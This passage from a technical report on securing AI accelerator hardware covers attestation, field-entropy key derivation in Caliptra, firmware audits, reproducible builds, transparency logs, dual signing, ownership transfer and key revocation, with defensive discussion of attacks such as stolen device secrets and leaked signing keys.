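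These results show that the tools can detect a plain mismatch. They provide little evidence that the tools would stop a skilled attacker, because none of the mismatch tests used a physical part disguised as the original. NIST describes the work as neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to defeat the defences. Some of the software was only a prototype. None of the machines was an AI server, and Intel's tool reads parts such as processors, memory and power supplies, but not accelerators.

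The project also showed that a component list needs upkeep. If a technician replaces a faulty memory module, the machine fails its checks until someone issues a new list or a delta certificate. In a data centre with frequent repairs, staff could get used to dismissing mismatches as the result of repairs.

### Alterations that a component list does not show

An inventory scan detects only parts that report their identity. It would miss a chip like the one Bloomberg described, attached to the wires between a controller and its memory, so the machine would still match its parts list.

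Many parts identify themselves with plain text that anyone can copy. For example, a certificate from NIST's project lists a chassis with the manufacturer "HP" and the model "10". A counterfeit memory module could return whatever maker and serial number are listed. A part with its own private key, such as one of the Seagate drives, is much harder to imitate.

Some of the inventory also comes from the boot firmware, which could report the expected values if it is malicious. NSA notes that a server's TPM is typically an add-on. A carrier could therefore move the genuine TPM to a counterfeit server whose firmware reports the original serial numbers, and a simple comparison might succeed. Dell's tool is harder to fool because it also challenges the BMC, which has a separate key.

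Even a perfect comparison shows only that the machine still has the parts the assembler listed. If the assembler deliberately fitted a malicious network card, the signed list would include that card. Component lists are therefore mainly useful at level 1 and offer little protection at level 2, where the owner also distrusts the assembler.

### The first attestation report

A component list identifies parts but does not usually show what firmware they run. The owner therefore sends a random number to each chip that supports attestation, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and its firmware measurements. In NIST's project, the Seagate drives answered a challenge to prove their identity and then signed their firmware hashes together with 16 random bytes.

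The project team could check these hashes because it had received the expected values from a source other than the drive. Without such values, an owner can only record the first hashes as a baseline. The owner can then detect later changes, but not firmware that was already malicious on delivery.

The first report also relies on the factory identity, so anyone with a copy of the chip's unique device secret (UDS) can sign an equally valid one.

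### How random bits create a new identity

Caliptra has empty fuses for field entropy, random bits that the chip receives after delivery. The chip combines these bits with the UDS to derive an owner-site identity, which the standards call the LDevID. Field entropy is optional, and CHIPS Alliance designed it mainly for buyers of new parts.

In its specification of Caliptra's read-only code, CHIPS Alliance sets out the derivation. It uses HMAC, a way to compute a message authentication code from a hash function. At each cold start, the chip does the following:

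1. It derives an intermediate secret, A, from the UDS. The factory key pair also comes from A.
2. It computes B = HMAC(A, "ldevid_cdi"), where the text in quotation marks is a fixed label.
3. It computes C = HMAC(B, F), where F is the unscrambled field entropy.
4. It derives the owner-site key pair from C.
5. It signs a certificate for the new public key with the factory private key, then clears that private key from its key vault.

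Someone who has stolen the UDS can compute A and B, but to compute C they also need F, which did not exist when the chip was in the factory. Changing even one bit of F produces an unrelated key pair.

CHIPS Alliance's documents give different layouts for the fuses. The main specification describes two slots of 16 bytes, while the provisioning guide lists four slots of 8 bytes. Both layouts total 32 bytes. The command for erasing these fuses has four options, which fits the provisioning guide.

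The division matters to an owner who fills only one slot. An 8-byte slot has 2⁶⁴ possible values. An attacker with the UDS and the key that unscrambles the fuses could try each value, compute the resulting public key and compare it with the one in the chip's certificate. At a trillion attempts per second, the search would take at most seven months. Trying every value of a 16-byte slot at the same speed would take about 10¹⁹ years. An owner whose chips have 8-byte slots should therefore fill at least two at once.

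### Programming the fuses

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* describes how a slot is programmed. The owner's software requests a one-time, 32-byte random number from the chip. It then uses a secret key to compute an authorisation code from the random number, the command and the slot number. The chip checks the code and permanently programs the slot. Chip vendors do not have to support this command, so a buyer should ask whether they do before ordering.

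The request contains no random bits. According to CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification*, only Caliptra's own running firmware can program these fuses, so the bits presumably come from the chip's random number generator, and the owner triggers their creation without choosing them. This protects well against a test firm that copied the UDS, but poorly against a designer or foundry that rigged the generator, because they could predict the new bits too.

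Programming can also disable a chip. Some chips protect a record of their owner with a key that depends on the owner-site identity. New field entropy changes that key, so the firmware must save the record and sign it again after the reset. CHIPS Alliance warns that failing to do this may "brick" the device or require a recovery procedure. Trying the process on a few accelerators first would be sensible.

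### A thousand accelerators with stolen secrets

Suppose 1,000 accelerators arrive, each with Caliptra 2.1, and an attacker has a copy of every UDS and the unscrambling key. The stolen secrets take up 64 kilobytes, at 64 bytes each.

Before onboarding, the attacker can compute every accelerator's factory private key and, because the field entropy slots are still blank, every owner-site key. The attacker can then use a laptop to sign a report that accelerator 417 is running approved firmware, whatever it is actually running, and a remote verifier cannot distinguish this report from a genuine one. A counterfeit containing accelerator 417's UDS would also pass its first attestation.

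During onboarding, the owner tells accelerator 417 to program its field entropy and restart. The accelerator derives a new key pair and sends out the public key with a certificate signed by its factory key. An attacker who can intercept this message and has stolen the factory key can substitute their own public key and sign a certificate for it. The owner then receives a certificate that has a valid signature and chains to the vendor. If the owner registers the attacker's key, the attacker can impersonate accelerator 417, and the real accelerator will fail the owner's checks.

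The factory certificate therefore can't be the only evidence for the new key. It shows that someone with the factory private key signed the certificate, and in this example two parties have that key. The owner also needs to know that the message came from the physical chip. CHIPS Alliance likewise requires an onboarding process that resists a remote attacker who intercepts messages and has the stolen UDS.

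After an uncompromised onboarding, the owner has a register of 1,000 public keys. The attacker can still create a new key pair and sign a certificate for it as accelerator 417, but the key won't match the register. To forge a report that the owner would accept, the attacker would have to guess up to 256 random bits or read them from the chip's fuses. CHIPS Alliance advises owners not to accept any other owner-site key based on the factory identity unless the device goes through onboarding again.

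The attacker could still deceive outsiders, such as a cloud customer who checks only the vendor's certificate chain. This customer would accept the forged report because they do not have the owner's register. The owner can address this by signing the new keys with its own certificate authority. Caliptra has an optional command that exports a certificate request for the owner-site key. The customer then has to trust the owner's certificate authority instead of the factory identity.

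OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a similar change in whom the owner must trust. The owner can look up factory certificates in a device registry, and needs to trust that registry only as long as they rely on the identity the chip's maker created.

### Protecting the onboarding itself

An isolated network keeps remote attackers away from the onboarding messages, but the messages could still pass through the server's BMC, which the assembler supplied along with its firmware. All 1,000 stolen secrets would easily fit in a BMC's storage, so malicious BMC firmware could replace the accelerators' new keys without contacting anyone outside the room.

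An owner at level 3 also distrusts the assembler, so it should not rely on the BMC as the only route to the accelerators. It could onboard them in a test machine it trusts. Alternatively, it could send each accelerator another challenge through the main processor and confirm that the answer matches the registered key, so that an attacker would have to control both routes.

These checks take time when thousands of devices arrive together. The Open Compute Project likewise finds the authenticated transfer of devices between owners difficult at the scale of the largest data centres, especially during first deployment and decommissioning. An owner who automates the process also has to protect the automation, because whoever controls it can enter false keys in the register.

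If a carrier swapped accelerator 417 for a counterfeit with the same UDS, the owner might add field entropy to the counterfeit and register its new key as accelerator 417's. CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker cannot fully impersonate the part at this stage, so the owner still depends on the inspection and the component checks to justify that assumption.

### Repairs, resale and revocation

An accelerator sent back to the vendor for repair already contains its field entropy. CHIPS Alliance says that field entropy does not protect against attackers who obtain the fuse data of such a device. Someone at the repair centre who read both the UDS and the field entropy could compute the owner-site key and impersonate the accelerator once it is back with the owner.

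The owner can prepare for this by leaving some fuses blank. On a chip with two 16-byte slots, the owner could fill one at first delivery and the other after a repair. Filling the second slot would create a new key that the repair centre could not compute from the old fuse data. The accelerator would need to go through the protected onboarding again, and no slots would be left for another repair.

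The previous owner of a second-hand chip may have used every slot. The chip can still attest, but the buyer has to consider who might have learned the existing values. Caliptra's read-only code can erase field entropy by setting every bit to one, which CHIPS Alliance intends for decommissioning or a change of owner. Erased slots can't hold new random bits, so if the seller erases all of them, the owner-site key again depends only on the UDS and a publicly known value. A thief with the UDS and the unscrambling key could then compute the owner-site key.

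Owner-site certificates also have no general online revocation service. CHIPS Alliance tells owners either to keep a list of the certificates they accept or to revoke a certificate authority higher in the chain. Revoking a higher authority could invalidate the certificates of many healthy accelerators along with the compromised one. An owner that keeps a list can remove accelerator 417 alone, but anyone else who relies on that accelerator's certificate will keep accepting it until the owner tells them.

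## Reviewing the firmware and building it independently

An owner who has registered an accelerator's new key can be fairly sure which chip signed a report and which firmware file that chip booted. But the hash in the report would still match if the vendor's programmers had left a flaw or hidden a backdoor in the firmware.

Somebody therefore has to examine the firmware itself. An owner can get four kinds of evidence about it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

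| Evidence | What the owner learns | What it costs the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's word | The vendor considers the firmware safe | Almost nothing |
| Confidential outside audit | Specialists examined one version | Fees, staff time and showing trade secrets to a few outsiders, again for each release |
| Published source code | Anyone can look for flaws, but the installed file may come from different code | The secrecy of the code, from competitors and attackers alike |
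| Published source code with a reproducible build | The installed file comes from the published code | The same loss of secrecy, plus the work of making every build identical |

### Taking the vendor's word

Even an honest vendor can make mistakes. Ivanov (2026), writing for the security company Binarly, describes a flaw in Supermicro's BMCs, disclosed in January 2025, that let attackers install malicious firmware. Supermicro released a fix, but Binarly's researchers bypassed it, and later bypassed the next set of fixes too. Both times, an owner who trusted the fix would have remained exposed.

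A large buyer can review firmware for itself, even without the source code. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team reverse-engineered widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

Some of the mistakes were basic. The BMC stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them. A flaw in the login code let an attacker run code without logging in, and the firmware lacked standard defences that would have made the flaw harder to exploit. From the BMC, the team could also write to the server's boot memory and switch off secure boot.

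NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which could then patch them for all its customers. But few owners have a team like NVIDIA's, and such a team can't know how many flaws it missed. A deliberate backdoor would probably be harder to find than these mistakes, because its author would have tried to disguise it.

### Confidential audits

In 2023, the Open Compute Project started S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a review programme for data-centre firmware. The launch statement, carried in MCADCafe's *Open Compute Project Tackles Data Center Hardware and Firmware Security*, lists two problems with earlier audits. Often only certain customers could see the results, and reviewers examined a device only once, so they missed flaws that later updates introduced.

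*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a review in which the vendor gives an approved security company its design documents and circuit diagrams. The reviewers agree on the attacks that the device should withstand, then look for weaknesses, usually with access to the source code. A basic review covers flaws that could compromise a single component. A broader one adds the interactions between components, and the most demanding also covers physical attacks. After the review, the vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewers test the fixes.

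The full report stays confidential. IOActive (2026), another company that offers these reviews, also provides a short, digitally signed report for publication. The vendor decides whether to publish it, so owners are more likely to see favourable reports. The reviewers have some leverage because they can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withheld too much information.

A device can't pass or fail a S.A.F.E. review. The programme originally had no list of required security properties, so buyers had to judge the findings for themselves. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting an audit service, the Open Compute Project added such a list in January 2026. The list's firmware requirements include rollback protection.

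According to Microsoft, AMD was one of the first companies to try publishing a short report on an AI accelerator, the MI300X. Caliptra's trademark rules may lead to more of these reports. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* explains that a manufacturer must complete an audit before claiming that a product uses Caliptra, and that many manufacturers combine this audit with a S.A.F.E. review.

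### The 2023 audit of Caliptra

Caliptra went through a S.A.F.E. review in 2023. Microsoft, one of its developers, hired the security company NCC Group to examine version 0.9. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the read-only code and the firmware. They made 26 findings: none critical, two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

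One of the high-risk flaws could have defeated secure boot. Caliptra checked new firmware with a hashing circuit that the rest of the chip could also use. A lock was supposed to prevent both from using the circuit at once, but Caliptra's check of the lock had a gap. A malicious chip could exploit this gap to make Caliptra verify a clean firmware file and then run a different one. The flaw was in the read-only code, which nobody can change in a finished chip, so finding it early was especially useful. The other high-risk flaw could make Caliptra sign an attestation with a different key from the one in the accompanying certificate.

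The auditors retested the code in October 2023. Their summary describes every finding as fixed, but their table lists one informational finding as a risk the developers accepted.

The auditors could read all the code, but the audit had limits. Caliptra's developers wrote the code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but switched off some of its checks in hundreds of blocks of code. The auditors didn't have time to review all these blocks, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach. The circuit design was formally outside their scope. The auditors also warned that another part of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware at that time, and that Caliptra had no reliable way to measure that part.

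### Building the same file twice

Published source code lets people outside the vendor's chosen audit firm look for flaws. But owners install a compiled file, produced by a program that translates the source into processor instructions. An intruder on the vendor's build server could add a backdoor during compilation. The vendor would then sign the altered file, and a reviewer who read only the source would not find the backdoor.

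With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes. If the hash of the vendor's file doesn't match the hash of an independent builder's, the files differ and somebody has to find out why. The comparison has to leave out the vendor's signature, since other builders can't reproduce it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that reproducible builds counter attacks in which a compromised build machine inserts malicious code.

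Most software doesn't compile to identical files every time by default. If a build tool writes the current time into a file, a build run a minute later will have a different hash. In *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) looked at 422 documented causes of mismatches. Timestamps accounted for 30% of them, randomness for 17% and the names of folders on the build machine for 16%. Developers know how to fix most of these, but the work is slow and largely manual. Someone also has to keep old versions of the tools so that others can repeat the build years later.

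Large projects have shown this is feasible. In November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in one version of the Linux-based system Debian were reproducible, as were 75.8% of those in Arch Linux. Drexel and colleagues checked Arch Linux themselves on a refurbished PC, although the largest packages needed a machine with more memory. One program that failed was fwupd, which installs firmware updates on Linux computers. The researchers traced the cause to its source code and submitted a fix.

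A reproducible build doesn't make the code any safer. If the published source contains a flaw, every builder will faithfully reproduce it.

### A compiler that adds a backdoor

Independent builders can all get the same malicious file if they use the same malicious compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this problem in his lecture for the 1983 Turing Award.

Suppose a compiler recognises the code that checks firmware signatures and secretly adds an exception for one attacker's key. A reviewer could find the malicious code in the compiler's source. But the attacker could add a second piece of code that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both pieces whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker could then delete both from the source, and every new compiler built with the old one would still contain them.

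Compiling the firmware with two different compilers and comparing the results wouldn't help, because different compilers normally produce different bytes from the same source. Diverse double-compiling avoids this difficulty by testing the compiler instead. The tester needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second, unrelated compiler:

1. The tester compiles the suspect's source with the unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source describes, although its bytes differ from the suspect's.
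2. The tester uses the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler has no backdoor and was built by compiling its own source with itself, the two files should be identical, because both come from the same source and compilers with the same behaviour should translate it in the same way. If the suspect contains Thompson's backdoor, the files will differ, because the unrelated compiler would not have added it.

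The unrelated compiler can have ordinary flaws, as long as it translates this source correctly and doesn't contain a matching backdoor. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read that source. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a timestamp. Some projects try to reduce the problem by building their compilers up from much smaller programs that people can check by hand.

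### Public logs and special builds

A vendor could publish clean firmware for everyone but sign a malicious build for one customer, perhaps because a government forced it to. An attacker who stole the vendor's signing key could also sign such a build. Owners with their own reference values would notice that the build's hash is unfamiliar, but an owner who gets reference values from the vendor might not, because the vendor could add the malicious build's hash to that owner's list.

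A transparency log is a public list of releases. Its operator can add entries but can't remove or change any without being detected. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. It signs and publishes this final hash, which would change if anyone altered an old entry. In a log of 1,048,576 releases, a machine needs 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, to confirm that its firmware is on the list.

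Machines or verifiers then reject any firmware that isn't in the log. To attack one customer with a special build, the vendor therefore has to log it, where everyone can see two builds of the same version. Microsoft points out that a thief using a stolen signing key would face the same problem, because the unexpected signature would appear in public.

A dishonest operator could still show the victim a different log from everyone else's. To prevent this, the victim has to compare the final hash with the one that other people received. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a log for Debian. Each user's update program checks the log, and separate monitors watch it for irregularities. The log also links each compiled file to its source code and to the person who approved it.

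Logging a release doesn't prove that it is harmless. If the vendor sends the same backdoor to every customer, the log will contain one ordinary-looking entry. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw in a logged release of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The flaw let an attacker write files with full administrative rights while a server started. One of the checks that could have stopped the attack was an empty function in source code that Apple had published. Publication helped only once someone examined the release. A researcher found the flaw using Apple's own research tools and received $150,000.

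### Who publishes logs in 2026

Apple has the most extensive software log among AI services. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, it promises to publish every production software image, including readable copies of some boot firmware. Users' devices send data to a server only if the server attests that it is running software listed in the log.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* includes firmware in its transparency commitments and promises to publish all binaries, with the full protections arriving gradually over the summer. It also describes a permanent ledger of the hardware in the fleet, but not of firmware releases. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. *Powering the next era of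 Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the software Google contributed for the host machines as open source and available for independent inspection.

Google's Private AI Compute service also has a log, which NCC Group examined in *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review*. But Google checks the service's machines against internal reference values, so outsiders have to trust that those values are right.

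Microsoft runs a public ledger of software signatures that can include firmware updates. It also describes a ledger for the hardware and firmware in its Azure cloud, including parts from other companies. No chip maker appears to keep a public log of the firmware for its own AI accelerators.

### Reference values from independent builders

A reviewed and reproducible build gives an owner reference values that don't come from the vendor:

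1. Reviewers examine a fixed version of the source code and publish what they find.
2. Several organisations independent of the vendor compile that version on their own machines.
3. Each calculates the measurement that a chip should produce when it starts the compiled file.
4. If the results agree, they sign the value and the owner gives it to the verifier.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in a pilot that tested a Google AI model with secret questions on a rented Nvidia H100 machine. Anyone can rebuild the software and calculate the expected measurements. All honest builders get the same values, so any one of them can expose a substituted file.

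The approach fails where the source is closed. Trask and colleagues still trust AMD or Intel for the lowest layers of processor firmware. They argue that every user gets the same code there, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one customer. That doesn't reassure an owner at distrust level 5, who distrusts the processor's designer. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* also found that, on the same family of Google machines, the virtual machine's boot firmware had a measurement but its source wasn't available.

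The gap also includes the accelerator. A verifier gets the expected measurements for Nvidia GPUs from Nvidia's service, as ksayid explains in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) urges companies to publish existing designs, such as that of Nvidia's GPU System Processor, a controller inside its GPUs.

When a vendor won't publish its code, an auditor's review can partly substitute for publication. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains* explains that a signed S.A.F.E. report is tied to a specific firmware version, so a verifier can match it against the chip's measurement. The report works as a second signature, which helps if someone has compromised the vendor's signing process. The report is much stronger evidence if the auditor compiled the source itself, because if the auditor only copied the hash of a file from the vendor,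 that file may not match the reviewed code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that two parties who distrust the designer and can't share their code could jointly simulate an approved boot on a machine that keeps the code secret, and record the measurements. Both parties would first need other reasons to trust that machine and its firmware.

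## Signing, installing and updating firmware

Reviewing a firmware file is useful only if the accelerator runs that file and rejects others. The chip checks digital signatures to distinguish them. In the simplest arrangement, only the vendor signs firmware, so the vendor decides what the chip will run. Newer designs can also require the owner's signature, which lets the owner block firmware the vendor has signed.

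### From the signing key to the running chip

The vendor keeps its private signing keys in tamper-resistant HSMs. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a set of requirements from the Open Compute Project, recommends two layers of keys. A root key signs a short list of other keys, and those keys sign the firmware, so the vendor rarely needs the root key and can keep the HSM that holds it offline.

The chip's fuses hold only a hash of the vendor's public keys, which takes up less space than the keys themselves. The full keys arrive with the firmware. CHIPS Alliance specifies 12 steps that Caliptra's read-only code goes through before it runs a firmware image. In outline, the code does the following:

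1. It hashes the vendor's key list in the image and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It does the same for the owner's keys, if the fuses hold a hash of them.
3. It confirms that nobody has revoked the vendor's key.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature and the owner's signature. Both cover a table of contents, which lists the hash of each program in the image.
5. It hashes each program and compares the result with the table.
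6. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

If the chip skipped the comparison with the fuses, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with their own key and put the matching public key in the image. In Kelly's example, the chip also copies the image into its internal memory before checking it, so nobody can swap the image between the check and its use.

If a check fails at a cold start, Caliptra reports a fatal error and does not run the firmware. Kelly requires that such a failure never leave a device permanently unusable. The device should keep trying its other sources, such as a second copy in flash memory, and any recovery firmware must pass the same signature checks. When Caliptra 2.1 runs as a complete security subsystem, the BMC or a similar component sends it the firmware image. A malicious BMC could withhold the image or send an old one,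 but it could not alter the image without invalidating the signatures.

Caliptra can also replace its own firmware while the machine keeps running. It repeats the checks and requires the owner's key to stay the same. Somebody still has to write the new image to permanent storage, or the next restart will load the old one.

### Two signatures

With dual signing, the chip runs firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it. Kelly requires chips with this feature to enforce both signatures equally, so neither party can override the other.

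Requiring the owner's signature as well as the vendor's prevents the vendor from forcing an update on the owner. If the vendor signed a malicious build for one owner, or a thief signed one with a stolen key, that owner's chips would reject the build until the owner signed it too. The owner can also require a review before signing, for example by waiting until several independent builders have produced the same file.

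Dual signing doesn't help if both parties sign flawed firmware. It also doesn't let the owner replace the vendor's code without the vendor's signature. If the vendor stopped supporting an old accelerator, the owner could write a fix, but the chip wouldn't run it unless the vendor signed it. OpenTitan gives owners more freedom. According to Open Se Cura, a project that hosts a copy of OpenTitan's design, the owner signs the bootloader and the operating system kernel, and so can replace both.

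Caliptra's specification makes the fused hash of the owner's key optional. If those fuses are blank, the chip takes the owner's public key from the firmware image and uses it until the next cold start. Anyone could then sign as the "owner", and only the vendor's signature would protect the chip at start-up. The chip includes a hash of the owner's key in one of its certificates, so a verifier can detect the wrong key, but only after the firmware has started.

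### How the owner's key enters the chip

The most direct method is to burn a hash of the owner's key into the fuses. CHIPS Alliance's main specification allows this after delivery, but its provisioning guide lists it as a factory step. A factory step suits a cloud company that orders its own chips but is impractical for someone who buys accelerators on the open market.

A fused key also ties the hardware to one owner. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, an article on reusing data-centre equipment, explains that this makes refurbished servers hard to resell securely. An undated set of firmware requirements from the Open Compute Project rules out systems whose owners must choose permanent keys in advance. It calls for systems to support at least eight changes of owner. End users considered eight too few, but chipset vendors had said their current products could not handle more.

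The project's interest in the subject comes from how much firmware can do. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* notes that it typically has full access to a system's memory, processors and even voltage regulators. In its newer ownership specification, written by Nvidia engineers, the Open Compute Project uses two owner keys. A signing key approves firmware, and a locking key authorises changes of ownership. The owner can choose from three arrangements:

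| Arrangement | What the chip keeps | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile | The signing key, until the power goes off | Owners who can reinstall the key and check the machine at every start |
| Locked | Both keys, even without power | Owners who need the key to persist, or who ship machines to hostile places |
| Disabled | Only the locking key | Owners who rely on the vendor's signature but want to stop others from claiming the chip |

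CHIPS Alliance's technical document *Device Ownership Transfer* describes how Caliptra stores the locked keys without burning them into fuses. The chip writes the keys into a record in ordinary flash memory and protects the record with a MAC. It derives the MAC key from a secret in the chip and a counter in the fuses. The chip is locked when the count is odd and unlocked when it is even.

Suppose the counter is at 0. When the owner locks the chip, the chip writes a record that is valid only at a count of 1, then burns one fuse bit to reach 1. At every later start, it checks the record and loads the owner's key. To release the chip, the owner signs a challenge with the locking key. The chip then burns another bit to reach 2 and erases the record. If someone restored the old record after the next owner had moved the counter to 3, its MAC would no longer match.

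Each change burns one bit, so 128 fuse bits would be enough to lock and unlock the chip 64 times. CHIPS Alliance's example gives about 128 cycles for the same number of bits, which appears to be a mistake. Owners can also put these commands in the firmware image, according to CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*. Replacing a key burns two bits, which keeps the count odd and the chip locked.

### Passing the chip to a new owner

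A seller unlocks the chip and switches it off. The chip loses the seller's signing key and returns to its default state, in which it accepts firmware signed only by the vendor. The buyer then installs new keys, and the two owners never need to exchange keys.

The drawback is that the chip accepts whoever installs keys first. A carrier at distrust level 1 could lock an accelerator with its own keys before delivery. The buyer might then be unable to install firmware, or might receive a chip running firmware the carrier had approved. If the chip also requires the vendor's signature, the carrier could install only firmware the vendor had signed. The Open Compute Project accepts this risk in return for simpler operations, and relies on attestation and recovery to limit it. A buyer should therefore check the chip's ownership status before using it.

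OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* is stricter: either the chip's maker or the previous owner must sign the new owner's keys, so a carrier can't claim a chip by reaching it first. But the buyer then needs the seller or the maker to cooperate. OpenTitan protects transfers with a random 64-bit challenge, and can be configured so that the unlock key can't be used to change the owner.

The Open Compute Project's documents differ on whether the vendor should be able to remove an owner's keys. Kelly's requirements forbid manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys, backdoor keys or recovery keys. The newer specification gives the vendor an override for repairs, because some owners will lose their locking keys or return chips that are still locked. Vendors can choose whether to let owners switch off the override.

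In Caliptra's version, the vendor's recovery key has the highest privilege in the system. The override returns a chip to its unclaimed state, and the command can arrive through the BMC, so the chip doesn't need to be at the vendor's repair centre. CHIPS Alliance treats the override as permanently off if the fuses for the recovery key are blank. An owner who wants the override off should confirm that the factory locked those blank fuses against later writing. They would also need good backups of the locking key and the ownership record, since losing both could leave the chip unusable.

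### Revoking keys and blocking old versions

If someone steals a signing key, the vendor has to make chips stop accepting it. Caliptra's key list holds up to four elliptic-curve vendor keys, and each has a fuse bit that revokes it. The fuse map for version 2.1 has 16 slots for hashes of key lists.

The owner should revoke the old key only after the vendor has signed new firmware with a replacement key and the owner has installed it in both the main and the backup storage. Otherwise, the chip would reject its backup firmware. Kelly also forbids revoking a key unless another valid one remains, so the last key becomes permanent.

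Some revocation lists are in ordinary updatable storage, and updates to them have to reach every machine. In July 2024, Microsoft blocked some boot programs that could bypass secure boot. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that the UEFI Forum's list, which other suppliers relied on, lacked this update for about six months.

Revoking a key blocks everything the vendor signed with it, including good firmware. A version counter is more selective. Suppose release A has security version 5 and a serious flaw, which the vendor fixes in release B, security version 6.

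| Stage | Fuse counter | Will A start? | Will B start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| After the owner installs B | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| After the owner raises the counter | 6 | No | Yes |

Even after B is installed, an attacker could reinstall A, because A still has a valid signature and its version is not below the counter's value. Once the counter reaches 6, Caliptra rejects A regardless of its signatures.

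But the owner can't lower the counter. If B turned out to crash long training runs, the owner could not go back to A, so it makes sense to test B on a few machines first. CHIPS Alliance requires counters to be able to reach at least 64 and expects vendors to raise the security version sparingly. If release C only adds a feature, it can keep security version 6, and the owner can move freely between B and C.

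Two settings can weaken protection against firmware rollback. One fuse turns off Caliptra's version check entirely, for servers in which another chip checks versions. The Open Compute Project's ownership specification also lets the owner set a minimum version, but this resets to the vendor's baseline when the chip changes owners. A buyer should set a new minimum immediately, because the chip may otherwise accept an old release with a known flaw.

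### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a vendor's private elliptic-curve key from the public key, then sign any firmware. A chip whose read-only code can check only elliptic-curve signatures will depend on them for its whole life. Kelly's requirements recommend only elliptic-curve signatures and RSA, an older method with the same weakness.

Caliptra 2.1 can require two signatures from each signer: an elliptic-curve signature and one that should resist quantum computers, made with either LMS or ML-DSA-87. An attacker would have to break both methods, so owners are also protected if someone finds a flaw in the quantum-resistant one.

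| Method | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (P-384) | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 48 times as long as an elliptic-curve one. Dual signing increases the signatures in an image from 192 bytes to 9,446, which is still small for a data-centre chip. The hash of the key list is 48 bytes long whichever method the vendor uses, so it takes up no extra space in the fuses.

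LMS signatures are shorter but harder to manage. With Caliptra's settings, one LMS key can make only 32,768 signatures. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and reusing a one-time key could let someone forge a signature. The signing system therefore has to track reliably which one-time keys it has used, even after a crash or a restored backup. The vendor can have 32 LMS keys, enough for about a million signatures, and CHIPS Alliance recommends creating them in HSMs at different locations.

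Other server firmware is further behind. In October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani wrote that the work on UEFI boot firmware consisted of discussions and a few proofs of concept. They expected updating every component to take years.

### Leaked keys and test keys

Matrosov and Pagani work for Binarly, which sells firmware security tools, and their talk covers several failures to keep signing keys secret. In 2023, a ransomware group stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI, including source code and several private keys. In March 2025, Binarly learned that another manufacturer, Clevo, had included private keys in a firmware update package.

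Leaks like these have exposed keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's boot firmware before it runs. Boot Guard relies on a key hash permanently burned into the fuses. Affected machines therefore remain vulnerable years after a leak, unless the design has spare keys and a way to revoke the old one.

PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in 2024, arose because manufacturers including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro shipped products with test keys that were not meant for customers. The keys were test versions of the platform key, the top key in UEFI secure boot, and came in sample code from the firmware supplier AMI. Their certificates carried the name "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one test key was public on GitHub for about six months in 2023.

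Binarly checked 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found 22 different non-production (test) keys. About 10% of the images used one of them, as did 8% of those from the most recent four years. By October 2025, Binarly had found almost no affected firmware from that year. But these figures count images, so they don't show how many older machines are still running with a test key.

AMD made a similar mistake with microcode, the code that controls a CPU's low-level operations. Google researchers found that, from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, AMD's processors checked microcode signatures using an example key from a NIST publication. This let the researchers forge microcode updates that the processors accepted. In one demonstration, they made the instruction that should produce random numbers always return 4.

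### Faulty and missing checks

Signatures also fail when the code that checks them has flaws. For example, Binarly repeatedly bypassed Supermicro's BMC fixes. Ivanov (2025) explains that the original flaw came from the design of the BMC's firmware authentication, and that a related flaw also defeated the BMC's root of trust. Servers with this extra protection could therefore still have been exposed.

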